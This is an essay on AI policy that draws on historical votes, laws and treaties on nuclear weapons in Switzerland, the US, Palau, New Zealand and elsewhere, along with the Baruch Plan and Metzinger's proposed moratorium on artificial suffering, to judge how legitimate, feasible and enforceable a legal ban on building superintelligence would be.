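The proposed ban covered the manufacture, import, transit, storage and use of nuclear weapons and their essential parts in Switzerland. *Die Mehrheit in der Deutschschweiz verhindert ein Atomwaffenverbot* (Bolliger 2010) reports that the campaigners called nuclear defence collective suicide and said that a bomb would make a small country a target. Their opponents thought a ban premature because small, "clean" bombs might soon be possible. On 1 April 1962 voters rejected the ban by 537,138 to 286,895, with 34.8% in favour. All the voters were men, because Swiss women could not vote nationally until 1971.

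The Social Democrats, who were split over the ban, had written a milder initiative. It would have let the army acquire nuclear weapons only if voters approved. This is the closest precedent for a popular veto over building a device, and the two sides argued largely about who should decide. Bolliger (2010) recounts in *Das Volk überlässt den Entscheid über die atomare Bewaffnung dem Parlament* that the Social Democrats thought it a betrayal of democracy to consult voters on minor matters but not on this one. They added that the authorities often followed the generals and experts uncritically. Their opponents asked voters to trust politicians, who could act faster.

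The Federal Council also argued from secrecy. If it kept the details of a weapon secret, voters might make the wrong decision out of ignorance. If it published them, a foreign supplier might refuse to deliver, or an enemy might learn how to counter the weapon. (Robert Dahl's later criticism of nuclear guardianship applies to this argument almost word for word.)

The Swiss Federal Council's *Rapport du Conseil fédéral à l'Assemblée fédérale* (1963) records 274,061 votes for the proposed veto and 451,238 against on 26 May 1963. The veto won 37.8% of the vote, only three percentage points more than the earlier proposal for an outright ban, and fewer people voted for it because turnout had fallen. Opponents had told voters that the veto was really another attempt at a ban, which may explain why it did so little better.

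Even if the initiative had passed, it would have applied only to the decision to arm. Scientists could still have designed a bomb and the government could still have stockpiled uranium, so voters might not have been asked until the weapon was nearly ready. A law on superintelligence with the same wording would let a developer do almost all the work short of completing the system.

### Why the Swiss never built one

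The votes encouraged the bomb's supporters. Cerutti writes in *Neutralité et sécurité* that the two defeats gave the military a reason to persevere and practically obliged the government to keep the option of a bomb open. In November 1963 three physicists reported that a bomb programme using enriched uranium would cost about 720 million francs over 35 years, and one using plutonium 2.1 billion over 27 years. They thought the country could probably afford it. By May 1964, military planners wanted an initial 50 bombs for the air force's new Mirage jets.

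The purchase of Mirage jets then ruined the plan. *Historical Outline on the Question of Swiss Nuclear Armament* (Stussi-Lauterburg, 1996) reports that the government asked for 871 million francs to buy 100 Mirages in 1961, and for another 576 million in April 1964. Parliament opened an inquiry, concluded that the government had misled it, and cut the order to 57 jets. The chief of the general staff and the commander of the air force left their posts. The chief of staff had asked for 20 million francs to continue the nuclear studies on the day of the government's second request, and in June the Federal Council allowed him one expert.

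Switzerland signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and ratified it in 1977, although a small committee kept studying nuclear weapons until 1988. By ratifying the treaty, parliament accepted a ban much like the one voters had rejected in 1962. Parliament's main reasons had little to do with either popular vote.

The campaigners may have achieved more while the votes were still pending. In 1960 the defence minister wanted to ask the nuclear powers whether they would sell Switzerland a bomb. The foreign minister, Max Petitpierre, objected, partly because people would accuse the government of trying to pre-empt the two initiatives. He had other good reasons, including that all three powers would probably refuse, and the cabinet took his side. The initiatives were therefore at most one of several reasons the government held back.

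### The American freeze

In 1982 Americans voted on a nuclear freeze, a proposal that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Wisconsin was the first state to vote, in September, with 75.8% in favour, according to Ballotpedia's *Wisconsin International Nuclear Weapons Reduction Negotiations Advisory Question (September 1982)*. Nine more states voted in November, and only Arizona rejected the freeze. The Orlando Sentinel's *Arms-limit issues win in 38 areas* reported that the freeze won in 38 of the 39 states, cities and counties that considered it on election day. The vote was closest in California, where 52.3% were in favour, according to the records of UC Law San Francisco (1982).

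These votes could not impose a freeze, because a state has no power to negotiate with a foreign government. California's measure required the governor to write to members of the cabinet and Congress. New Jersey's secretary of state had 20 days to report the result to the president and the leaders of Congress.

The freeze therefore depended on politicians taking notice. In May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a resolution for a freeze by 278 votes to 149. Later that month the House voted to release money for the MX, a new nuclear missile, and in October the Senate rejected the freeze. Ronald Reagan never accepted it, but in 1987 he signed a treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev that eliminated a class of missiles. Historians disagree about how much credit for the treaty belongs to the movement and how much to Gorbachev.

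Politicians could ignore the result partly because voters who supported the freeze did not necessarily vote against politicians who opposed it. An organiser in Oregon observed that the areas most strongly in favour had also voted overwhelmingly for Reagan.

### Cambridge, Massachusetts

In 1983 a peace group called Mobilization for Survival proposed an ordinance to ban research, development, testing and production of nuclear weapons or their components in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The ban would have covered work at Draper Laboratory, where engineers were designing the guidance system for the MX missile. Companies would have had two years to convert to other work. After that, each violation could have brought a fine of up to $5,000 and 60 days in jail. The Harvard Crimson (1983) reported that 25 other cities had approved similar measures, but that Cambridge would have been the first to ban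 existing work.

About 1,500 of Draper's 1,800 employees worked on projects that the ordinance would have affected, and its defence contracts were reportedly worth between $100 million and $140 million. A poll that it commissioned in June found voters two to one in favour of the ban. Draper then organised a group called Citizens Against Research Bans, which hired public-relations consultants and recruited professors from Harvard and MIT.

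In November 1983, voters in Cambridge, Massachusetts, rejected a ban on developing nuclear weapons in the city by 17,331 to 11,667 (The Christian Science Monitor, *Initiative to halt local nuclear-weapons development fails in Cambridge, Mass*, 1983). Support had fallen from about two-thirds to 40% in five months.

The opponents' group raised $540,000, half of it from outside Massachusetts, as Gomez (1983), in *Corporations Helped Halt Nuclear Free Cambridge*, found in its official report. The donors included the weapons makers General Dynamics and Rockwell. AT&T, which gave $5,000, told Gomez that it regarded the money as a business expense. The ban's supporters raised about $35,000, so their opponents had roughly 15 times as much, or nearly $19 for every vote cast. (An article in Physics Today's *Cambridge nixes ban on nuclear-weapons activity* gives lower figures of over $400,000 and $23,000,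 apparently from before the final accounts.)

Mobilization for Survival blamed the money for its defeat. The money surely helped the opponents, but the campaign also gave voters arguments they may not have heard in June. Ernest May, the Harvard historian who chaired the opponents' group, said the ordinance would forbid even teaching about arms control. Its supporters replied that it exempted basic research and did not restrict speech. Draper's vice-president thought people came to see it as a bad law once they had heard all the arguments. He added that after the presidents of Harvard and MIT opposed the ban, liberals who supported a nuclear freeze "felt less guilty" about voting no.

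Neighbouring Somerville held an advisory vote on the same day on whether to prohibit the design and production of nuclear weapons. The measure seems to have passed by 9,388 votes to 6,919, although the columns in the City of Somerville's records have no labels. If so, the two cities voted in opposite ways on similar questions, perhaps because a yes vote in Cambridge would have closed down a large employer. Polls that show strong support for banning superintelligence may be like Draper's poll in June, since AI companies have hardly begun to campaign against a binding vote.

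### Oakland

In November 1988, 57% of voters in Oakland, California, approved Measure T, which created a nuclear-free zone with legal force. It gave companies two years to stop nuclear weapons work in the city, restricted the city's own dealings with weapons makers, and required advance notice before anyone moved radioactive material through Oakland, which has a major port and railway lines. Nevins's *The Constitutionality of Oakland's Nuclear Free Zone Ordinance* explains that the measure applied to any "person", including government agencies, so the city was claiming authority over the armed forces.

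Most of the city's politicians had not supported the measure, but in May 1989 Oakland told the federal government that it would try to enforce it. President George H. W. Bush's administration sued in September. Under the US Constitution, valid federal law overrides state and local law, and the government claimed that Measure T intruded on two federal powers:

- **National defence.** The Christian Science Monitor's *Oakland Ban Draws Controversy* quotes the complaint as saying that states and cities may not regulate "any matter relating to the national defense".
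- **Nuclear energy.** Congress had given federal agencies control of nuclear materials, so a city could not add its own prohibitions.

Judge John Vukasin accepted both arguments on 27 April 1990, in *United States v. City of Oakland*. He called the law "invalid on its face" (Los Angeles Times, 1990), meaning that the conflict was clear from the law's text and the government did not have to wait for the city to prosecute somebody. At the time, 169 American cities called themselves nuclear-free, but most of their declarations were symbolic and gave the government no reason to sue.

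Oakland's voters would have lost even if they had been unanimous, because the Constitution gives decisions about national defence to a larger electorate. A state can do more when Congress leaves a matter to the states. In 1983 the Supreme Court upheld California's waste-disposal condition for new nuclear power stations. The court accepted that the state was worried about cost, which federal law let states regulate, rather than radiation safety, which was reserved for the federal government.

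Part of Measure T survived in practice. In 1992 the city council reaffirmed it as far as the law allowed. Oakland Wiki's *Measure T* notes that in 2013 the contractor chosen for part of a city surveillance centre turned out to violate the measure. Oakland could not forbid companies to build nuclear weapons, but it could still make it harder for those companies to do business with the city.

### Palau

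Palau, a group of islands east of the Philippines with about 15,000 people, was a United Nations trust territory that the United States administered. In 1979, 92% of its voters approved a constitution that forbade anyone to use, test, store or dispose of nuclear weapons there, unless 75% of voters agreed in a referendum on that specific question. The ban also covered chemical and biological weapons and nuclear power stations. The United States objected because it refused to say which of its ships carried nuclear weapons. Later that year Palauans rejected a version of the constitution that would have satisfied the United States, and in 1980 they approved the original again.

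The United States then offered a Compact of Free Association, under which Palau would govern itself and receive aid, while the United States took charge of its defence. The United States promised not to store or test nuclear weapons in Palau, but could send ships and aircraft there without revealing whether they carried any. A majority voted for the compact seven times between 1983 and 1990, but never the 75% required.

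In February 1986 the compact received 72.19% of the vote. That September, Palau's highest court ruled that this was not enough to approve it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Not Enough Voters Approved Pact With U.S., Palau Tribunal Rules*. A lawyer for the citizens who had sued wrote to the United Nations (1986) that the judges had found that several of the compact's provisions conflicted with the constitution's nuclear controls.

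President Lazarus Salii tried to change the rule instead. His government was running out of money and had sent most of its employees home. *The World : Palau Shifts Nuclear Stand* (Los Angeles Times, 1987) reported that Salii presented the choice as one of economic survival. In August 1987 about 71% of voters backed an amendment allowing a simple majority to approve the compact, and later that month they approved the compact itself. Opponents sued, dropped their case after threats and violence, and then sued again. In 1988 the courts annulled the amendment because the government had not followed the correct procedure.

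In November 1992, Palau's voters lowered the threshold for approving the compact to a simple majority. A year later about 68% approved it, a smaller share than the one that had fallen short in 1986. It took effect on 1 October 1994. The Christian Science Monitor's *Palau Islanders Vote an End To Last UN Trust Territory* reports that Palau got some $450 million in aid and the United States got the right to open two bases. The ban on storing nuclear weapons remained in the compact, but American ships no longer had to prove that they carried none.

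Anti-nuclear campaigners thought a great power was making a tiny country vote repeatedly until it approved the compact. Nuclear Monitor's *Palau* (1994) accuses Washington of pressing for "one referendum after another". That describes the pressure fairly, but most voters had wanted the compact since 1983. A minority of between a quarter and two-fifths blocked it for a decade, and could do so only because nearly everybody had approved the constitution that gave them this power.

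The three-quarters rule could also be bypassed. The constitution allowed a simple majority of voters, with the support of three-quarters of Palau's 16 states, to pass an amendment that removed a conflict with the compact. This made the ban much easier to amend than to waive. A law that requires a large majority to lift a ban on superintelligence would need to require the same majority to change that rule.

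### New Zealand

New Zealand's ban came from its parliament. The Labour Party won the 1984 election after promising to keep nuclear weapons out of the country, and in February 1985 its prime minister, David Lange, turned away an American destroyer, the USS *Buchanan*, because the United States would not say whether it was carrying any. (Two Harvard students who proposed making their residence a nuclear-free zone that year told The Harvard Crimson that they didn't want New Zealand to show them up.)

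The New Zealand Nuclear Free Zone, Disarmament, and Arms Control Act of 1987 made the policy law. No citizen or resident may make, acquire or possess a nuclear explosive in New Zealand, and violators face up to ten years in prison. The prime minister may admit a foreign warship only if satisfied that it carries no nuclear weapons, and nuclear-powered ships may not enter port.

New Zealand lost mainly defence cooperation. The United States stopped most joint exercises, cut the intelligence it shared, and in 1986 suspended its promise to defend New Zealand under the ANZUS treaty, which also includes Australia. It did not impose the trade sanctions that many New Zealanders had feared. A poll for an official inquiry in 1986 found that people wanted both the ban and the alliance, and that a narrow majority would have accepted the ships if they had to choose. Parliament passed the Act anyway, and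 Labour won the next election two months later.

The National Party, which had opposed the Act, accepted it before returning to power in 1990, and no government has repealed it since. The dispute with Washington eased after the United States took nuclear weapons off its surface ships in the early 1990s. In 2016 the prime minister approved a visit by an American warship under the Act, the first in more than 30 years. By then the two countries were cooperating closely again, although the American promise of defence remained suspended.

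### The treaty of 2017

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons took effect on 22 January 2021, and more than 70 states have joined. Nearly all of them had already agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the new treaty mostly adds other duties, such as refusing to host or help with other countries' weapons and assisting the victims of nuclear tests. The nine nuclear-armed states have not joined, and they argue that a treaty cannot bind countries outside it, which is the ordinary rule of international law. All nine are modernising their arsenals.

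Supporters of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons hope to make the weapons disreputable enough that governments and banks will turn away from them. In June 2022, after Russia's nuclear threats over Ukraine, the treaty's members condemned all nuclear threats. That November the leaders of the G20, which includes Russia and five other nuclear-armed states, declared the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons "inadmissible". Campaigners credit the treaty with some of this wording. But the declaration did not restrain Russia much, since two years later it widened the circumstances in which it might use nuclear weapons.

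The treaty's influence on finance is just as hard to isolate. The Basel Peace Office's *A Nobel Effort* (2026) counts a Swiss law against financing nuclear weapons among the country's contributions to disarmament, but Switzerland passed that law before the treaty existed and has not joined the treaty. The Federal Council again decided against joining in 2024. According to the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW)*, campaigners have been collecting signatures for a popular vote on joining, which would be Switzerland's third on nuclear weapons.

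### Where a vote made a difference

| Vote | Question | In favour | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland, April 1962 | Ban nuclear weapons | 34.8% | Failed |
| Switzerland, May 1963 | Let the people decide on acquiring them | 37.8% | Failed |
| Wisconsin, September 1982 | Call for a mutual freeze | 75.8% | Advisory |
| California, November 1982 | Call for a mutual freeze | 52.3% | The governor had to send a letter |
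| Cambridge, November 1983 | Ban nuclear weapons work in the city | 40.2% | Failed |
| Oakland, November 1988 | Ban nuclear weapons work in the city | 57% | A federal judge struck it down |
| Palau, July 1979 | Adopt a constitution with a nuclear ban | 92% | Blocked the compact until 1993 |
| Palau, February 1986 | Approve the compact | 72.2% | Failed, because it needed 75% |
| Palau, August 1987 | Lower the bar to a simple majority | About 71% | The courts annulled it |
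| Palau, November 1993 | Approve the compact by a simple majority | About 68% | The compact took effect in 1994 |

The bans that held, in Palau and New Zealand, were national laws that no higher legislature could override, and domestic judges or ministers were willing to apply them. Oakland's voters wanted much the same ban, but the national government could override theirs. The United States could not strike down Palau's constitution, so it offered money and waited until Palauans changed the rule themselves. The freeze votes and the 2017 treaty could work only by persuading governments that remained free to ignore them.

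However, nobody in Palau or New Zealand was trying to build a bomb. Their laws kept out foreign ships and bases, which are hard to hide. In Switzerland, Cambridge and Oakland, people were working on nuclear weapons or planning to. Voters in Switzerland and Cambridge rejected bans, and the US federal government defeated Oakland's ban in court. None of these votes stopped work that was already under way.

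Austrian voters stopped a civilian nuclear project that was complete and ready to run. In November 1978, 50.5% of them voted against starting up the country's first nuclear power station, at Zwentendorf. The vote was binding, the owners were mostly public companies, and no higher government could overrule the result. The station has never produced nuclear power.

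## Where the comparison with nuclear weapons holds and where it fails

Supporters of a ban on superintelligence draw two conclusions from the history of nuclear weapons. Some conclude that a ban would be legitimate, because the law already forbids private citizens to build atomic bombs and so may forbid them to build anything as dangerous. Others conclude that a ban would be feasible, because treaties and inspections have kept most countries from getting the bomb and similar rules could work for superintelligence. Both arguments assume that the stakes are similar, but the argument for feasibility also assumes that building superintelligence, like building a bomb, requires physical inputs that inspectors can find and control.

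In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom imagines that physicists had found a way to set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of metal, some glass and an electric current. The public would have as much right to forbid such bombs as it has to forbid real ones, and more reason to do so, but the police could hardly enforce the ban without watching every home. If superintelligence turns out to be easy to build, the comparison with nuclear weapons could likewise support the public's right to ban it but offer little hope that a ban would work.

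| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Superintelligence | Effect on the case for a ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | Demonstrated on two cities | Possibly greater, but unproven | Strengthens it if the danger is real |
| Does harm require a decision to use it? | Almost always | Perhaps not | Strengthens it |
| Does possession deter others? | Yes | Unclear | Strengthens it if the first owner could disarm the rest |
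| Scarce inputs | Plutonium or enriched uranium | Advanced chips | Strengthens it for now, but less each year |
| Visibility of production | Leaves radioactive traces | Large data centres are visible, but their calculations are not | Weakens it |
| Copying the finished product | Each bomb needs its own material | Anyone with the file can copy it | Weakens a late ban, but favours an early one |
| Civilian value of the same work | Moderate | Very large | Weakens it |
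| Builders | States | Mostly companies | Strengthens it within a country |

### Harm, accidents and deterrence

Afina and Lewis (2023) argue in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, published by Chatham House, that the stakes are not known to be similar. Hiroshima and Nagasaki showed what nuclear weapons do, and Afina and Lewis cite calculations that fewer than 100 of these weapons could destroy the conditions for human habitation. They find "no hard scientific evidence" that AI poses an existential risk, and think talk of catastrophe is distracting people from harms already happening, especially to minorities and people in poorer countries.

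The contrast is less sharp than they suggest. Hiroshima proved that one bomb can destroy a city, but the claim that nuclear war could end human life depends on climate and harvest models. The figure of 100 is probably far too low, since most of these models predict famine at that level, not extinction. The evidence about AI has also grown since 2023, although incidents like the one at Hugging Face fall well short of proof. The argument from consent requires a grave risk but not proof of it, so the comparison can still support the public's right to decide.

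Superintelligence might be worse than nuclear weapons in one respect, because it could act without an order. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* observes that the use of nuclear weapons will always depend on political and military decisions. Accidents are possible, and in 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs, neither of which exploded. But *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) points out that a bomb is not a complex system that adapts to its surroundings, which makes its accidents easier to prevent. Governments have lived with thousands of warheads by controlling who may fire them. That method would fail with an agent that needs no order, so the case for forbidding anyone to build superintelligence is stronger than the case for forbidding anyone to build the bomb.

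Deterrence has also made the danger of nuclear weapons easier to manage. Once a country can retaliate after a surprise attack, more warheads add little to its security. Zaidi and Dafoe see no similar levelling off in the value of AI. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that even a crude bomb transforms a country's position, while AI becomes more useful by degrees. But it concedes that superintelligence might be an exception and give its creator a lasting advantage.

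Rivals might have a reason to strike before anyone finished building such an agent. Dan Hendrycks and two co-authors proposed in 2025 that governments rely on the threat of such strikes, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, describes the idea as each power being able to attack the others' AI infrastructure, which would deter them all from seeking dominance. Nuclear deterrence discourages countries from using a weapon they have, whereas this threat would discourage them from completing one. It would amount to a ban enforced by sabotage, without a vote or treaty, and a mistaken guess about a rival's progress could start a war.

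In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon doubts that AI as capable as people would end the mutual vulnerability of nuclear powers. If he is right, a country that lost the race could still deter attack with its nuclear missiles, so countries would have less reason to race or to strike first. But nuclear missiles deter governments, and they would do little against a superintelligence that no government controlled.

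### Materials, traces and copies

The argument about feasibility faces stronger objections. Afina and Lewis note that plutonium and enriched uranium leave measurable signatures, so routine inspections can detect tiny traces of secret work. AI is mainly software with many uses, and companies increasingly design it for everyone. They conclude that AI would be difficult or impossible to contain, especially when developers publish their models.

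Advanced chips are the closest equivalent to plutonium. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the best chips, using machines from one Dutch company, ASML. AI Frontiers doubts that this will last, because Chinese companies have a strong incentive to catch up, and smugglers have already brought large numbers of restricted Nvidia chips into China.

The amount of computing power that matters also keeps changing. Nuclear inspectors look for a "significant quantity" of material, roughly enough for one bomb. PRCP (2024), a peace research centre in Prague, explains that this is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 of uranium-235, but that an equivalent figure for computing power would fall whenever algorithms improved. Each year, AI developers need about a third as many operations as the year before to get the same result. If the plutonium needed for a bomb had fallen at that rate, 8 kilograms would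 have become about 300 grams after three years and 100 after four.

A stolen AI model, unlike a stolen warhead, can be copied. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. The thief can run as many copies as they have chips for, and the owner may never notice the theft. A ban therefore has to stop developers before they finish a model, since recovering every copy afterwards might be impossible.

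Control may still be possible. Hatz describes a 2023 study in which Mauricio Baker concluded that compliance with AI treaties might be no harder to check than compliance with nuclear arms control, provided that inspectors concentrated on chips and governments developed the methods in advance. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, written for the research institute RAND, Vermeer (2024) suggests different models for different kinds of AI. A system like the nuclear one could suit AI that threatens broad harm, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical assets that governments can monitor. For AI that is dangerous but widely accessible, he suggests learning from the rules on genetic engineering.

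The first superintelligence would probably need a very large data centre, which would put it in Vermeer's first group. Later ones would fall into the second group as training became cheaper. The critics are therefore probably right about AI in general, and about superintelligence in the long run, but physical controls could still delay the first superintelligence.

### Why so few countries built the bomb

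In the early 1960s John F. Kennedy warned that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Dozens could have built or bought them, but Vermeer counts only ten that have ever had them, including South Africa, which dismantled its own. Scarce materials alone cannot explain why so few have had them, because countries such as Germany and Japan had the money, the engineers and the reactors.

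In *How Viable Is International Arms Control for Military Artificial Intelligence?* (2019), Matthijs Maas, a scholar of AI governance, argues that norms slowed the spread of nuclear weapons once institutions had established them, and that organised groups of experts helped bring about arms control. He expects both to be useful for military AI. He is less hopeful about keeping a person in charge, because complex systems can fail faster than their operators can understand them. *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, also presents the nuclear taboo as a model for discouraging dangerous AI.

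The best reply to Afina and Lewis is that if many governments could have built a bomb and chose not to, a ban on superintelligence may not need a perfect bottleneck. A popular vote could even help create a norm against building it, by making it shameful for a country or company to do so.

The governments that gave up nuclear weapons did so on favorable terms. Many had a nuclear-armed ally to protect them, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty let them keep their nuclear power stations. They also gave up a weapon, not a source of wealth. AI Frontiers notes that nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. People already use AI in most industries, however, and hope superintelligence will cure diseases. A taboo on something many people want will be harder to maintain.

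The difference between state and private builders helps supporters of a ban, because a government that forbids companies to build a superintelligence can use its own courts and police without disarming itself. No court could make the United States or Russia give up its warheads. But the difference also makes control harder, because companies will keep advancing the science for commercial reasons even when no government is paying for it.

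Critics of the nuclear model usually recommend more ordinary institutions. Afina and Lewis suggest a regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration and an international body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses research for governments. Such a panel could help settle how dangerous superintelligence is, but it could not stop anyone from building it. A drug regulator's powers are mostly useful for products that testers can safely examine.

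### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up. The offer began with a report that Dean Acheson, a senior diplomat, and David Lilienthal, a public administrator, oversaw for the State Department. Their advisers, led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, thought inspections alone would fail, so they proposed a United Nations agency, the Atomic Development Authority, to own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. The agency would spread the plants among several countries so that no single country would have them all if the arrangement collapsed.

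The agency would also supply power stations with "denatured" material that was supposed to be unusable in a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that such material is not technically possible, though people at the time believed it was. A law that forbids superintelligence but permits other AI could fail because of a similar mistake about which part of the technology is safe.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan, and Baruch made it tougher. Williams (2005), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, quotes his opening words to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June: "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead." His main terms were:

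- Violators would face swift punishment, possibly including atomic attack, and no country could veto it.
- The process would begin with a survey of Soviet resources.
- The United States would hand over its bombs only at the end.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would ban the weapons first and destroy them within three months. Each country would punish its own violators, and the veto would remain. In December ten members of the commission voted for Baruch's plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which effectively ended the plan.

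Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined, meaning that several causes would each probably have been enough to produce it. The order of the steps favoured the United States, which could learn Soviet secrets and then withdraw. Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards, its scientific progress and its uranium supplies, and that his government wanted to see both before deciding whether to play. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would also have shown it which Soviet sites to bomb.

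Neither side much wanted an agreement. Stalin was committed to building his own bomb. Many American officials thought their monopoly would last and gave them power over other countries. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, compared American industry to an automobile and Soviet industry to an oxcart. Two of the government's science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned in 1944 that others could catch up within four years. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

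The American public influenced the debate, but not always in an informed way. Many people believed in a single "atomic secret" that would let the Soviet Union build a bomb if it leaked. Scientists had little success explaining that the basic science was already public and that the hard part was industrial, and opponents of international control exploited the mistake. This is a difficult precedent for anyone who wants to put a technical question to voters.

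A treaty on superintelligence would avoid the Baruch Plan's worst imbalance, because no country has a superintelligence to surrender. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would bind the United States and China to the same limits. But a halt would still either preserve one country's lead or let the other catch up, and both would have to open their data centres to inspectors. Hatz reports that Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND blame the Baruch Plan's failure on Soviet fears that it would lock in American dominance. In their view, the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. They think a comparable agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers agree on what stability would mean and see a benefit in restraint.

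ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* cites the SALT agreements of the 1970s, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited some of their missiles, as evidence that enemies can cooperate. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single body with a monopoly. A cap on the size of training runs is closer to partial enforcement, although a worldwide cap would still require inspections that Stalin would never have accepted.

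### Before or after a disaster

Baruch spoke ten months after Hiroshima, following a war that had killed tens of millions of people. Zaidi and Dafoe think the shock let governments discuss proposals that would normally have seemed naive. Attempts to restrain the technology before anyone had used it were less successful. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard began urging colleagues to keep their work on fission secret. His efforts had limited or ambiguous results, according to a study by Katja Grace that Hatz summarises.

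A ban on superintelligence would have to come at Szilard's stage. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026) describes international coordination as "close to impossible" under the current politics of AI. It advises governments and companies to prepare for a crisis caused by AI and work out how they would cooperate afterwards. This is sensible for disasters that people survive, and a treaty drafted in advance would be valuable in the weeks after one. But supporters of a ban fear that the first true superintelligence might kill everyone before a treaty could be signed.

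A disaster does not guarantee agreement. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came 23 years after Hiroshima, and four more countries had tested bombs by then. The bombing gave governments a reason to cooperate, but they also learned from it how useful the weapon was.

People can sometimes assess a danger before it occurs. In 1942 physicists on the American bomb project worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe and others were able to calculate that it would not because they understood the reactions involved. Nobody has a comparable theory of what a superintelligence would do. Voters would have to decide without a demonstration like Hiroshima or a calculation like Bethe's. They would still have the right to refuse the risk, but they would find it harder to persuade other countries to refuse it too.

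### An agent might have interests

A bomb cannot suffer, and nobody wrongs it by taking it apart. A conscious machine would be different, and this possibility lies behind Thomas Metzinger's call for a moratorium until 2050. Metzinger (2021), in *Artificial Suffering*, argues in three steps:

1. Nobody should risk increasing the amount of suffering in the universe without very good reasons.
2. Conscious machines might suffer on a vast scale and in a way that nobody could undo, and without a good theory of consciousness we can't calculate the risk.
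3. Anyone who wants to prevent this should also want to reduce our ignorance.

Metzinger therefore combines the ban with research that might justify ending the ban early, extending it or narrowing it. He proposes four conditions that any being must meet in order to suffer, including consciousness and a conscious model of itself. If engineers could reliably block one of these conditions, they could build the rest of the system without risking its suffering. Metzinger admits that the research might produce the first artificial suffering. He also worries that companies would find suffering useful, because a machine that cannot escape a bad state might learn faster.

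His ban would not cover the same machines as a ban on superintelligence. He sees no necessary link between intelligence and consciousness, so a fairly stupid machine might suffer intensely and a highly intelligent one might feel nothing.

*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) objects that Metzinger's argument rests on a category error common in discussions of AI. An open peer review of that paper (2024) adds that the argument would require a massive decrease in the human population. That goes too far, since people who already exist have a claim to go on living that possible machines lack. The objection is harder to answer if it is about having children, because every birth risks adding to the world's suffering. Metzinger could reply that parents know far more about what a human life is like than engineers know about a machine's, and that they often have very good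 reasons for having children.

Metzinger also complains that the self-conscious machines of the future have no representation in any country's politics. In a popular veto, people would vote on whether such machines may exist, and the machines would have no say. But he himself says that possible persons do not suffer. If a ban works, nobody loses anything by it, just as a couple who decide against having a child do not wrong the child they might have had.

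A ban could still make the world worse without wronging anyone. Suppose a company could create a million conscious machines, of which 900,000 would be happy and 100,000 miserable. Philosophers who judge outcomes by total well-being might favour creating them if the happiness was great enough. Metzinger gives priority to preventing the misery. Many people hold a related view about children. They think the prospect of a wretched life is a strong reason not to have a child, but the prospect of a happy life is little or no reason to have one. On that view, the machines' interests can only count in favour of a ban, though philosophers have struggled to explain why misery and happiness should count so differently.

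The comparison with nuclear weapons weakens if somebody breaks the law and builds a conscious machine, because destroying the machine might wrong it. If it is also a superintelligence, the American bill's sponsors would have it destroyed. The danger might justify that, much as self-defence can justify killing a person, but dismantling a bomb needs no such justification. A gentler law could require officials to switch the machine off and store a copy until they knew more. They would then have to guard the copy, because a thief with enough chips could use it to restart the agent elsewhere.

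## Enforcing a ban on companies with money and political influence

Officials have to take a forbidden machine from its owner before they can destroy it or lock it away. The most likely owners are a few large companies, which are easy to find but can afford to fight a ban for years. Some could also move the work to another country.

### Prison and dissolution

Under the American bill, certain company decision-makers who recklessly break the law could be imprisoned for up to 20 years, as could individuals who do so outside any company, Tom's Guide reports. An ordinary engineer at a laboratory therefore seems to be in less danger than the executive who approved the project. The company would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which according to MeriTalk is forced dissolution, meaning the loss of its charter and a permanent end to its business. It could also forfeit intellectual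 property and other assets connected with the violation.

Recklessness usually means knowing about a serious risk and ignoring it, so executives' own warnings would help prosecutors prove that they knew. In the week Sanders and Casar introduced the bill, Dario Amodei said that badly managed AI could endanger humanity as a whole, according to Global News' *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*. His lawyers could answer that someone who says this in public and spends heavily on safety is not ignoring the risk.

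Dissolution is a difficult penalty to use. In 2002 a jury convicted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen of obstructing justice after its staff shredded documents about Enron. The firm stopped auditing, and most of its 28,000 American employees had to find other work. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. Prosecutors have since often preferred to settle with large companies for a fine and a promise to reform, and they would probably be even more reluctant to destroy a company whose software hospitals and government offices use every day. Dissolving a company also leaves its engineers free to join a rival, unless the law bars them from the field, as American regulators can bar people from banking.

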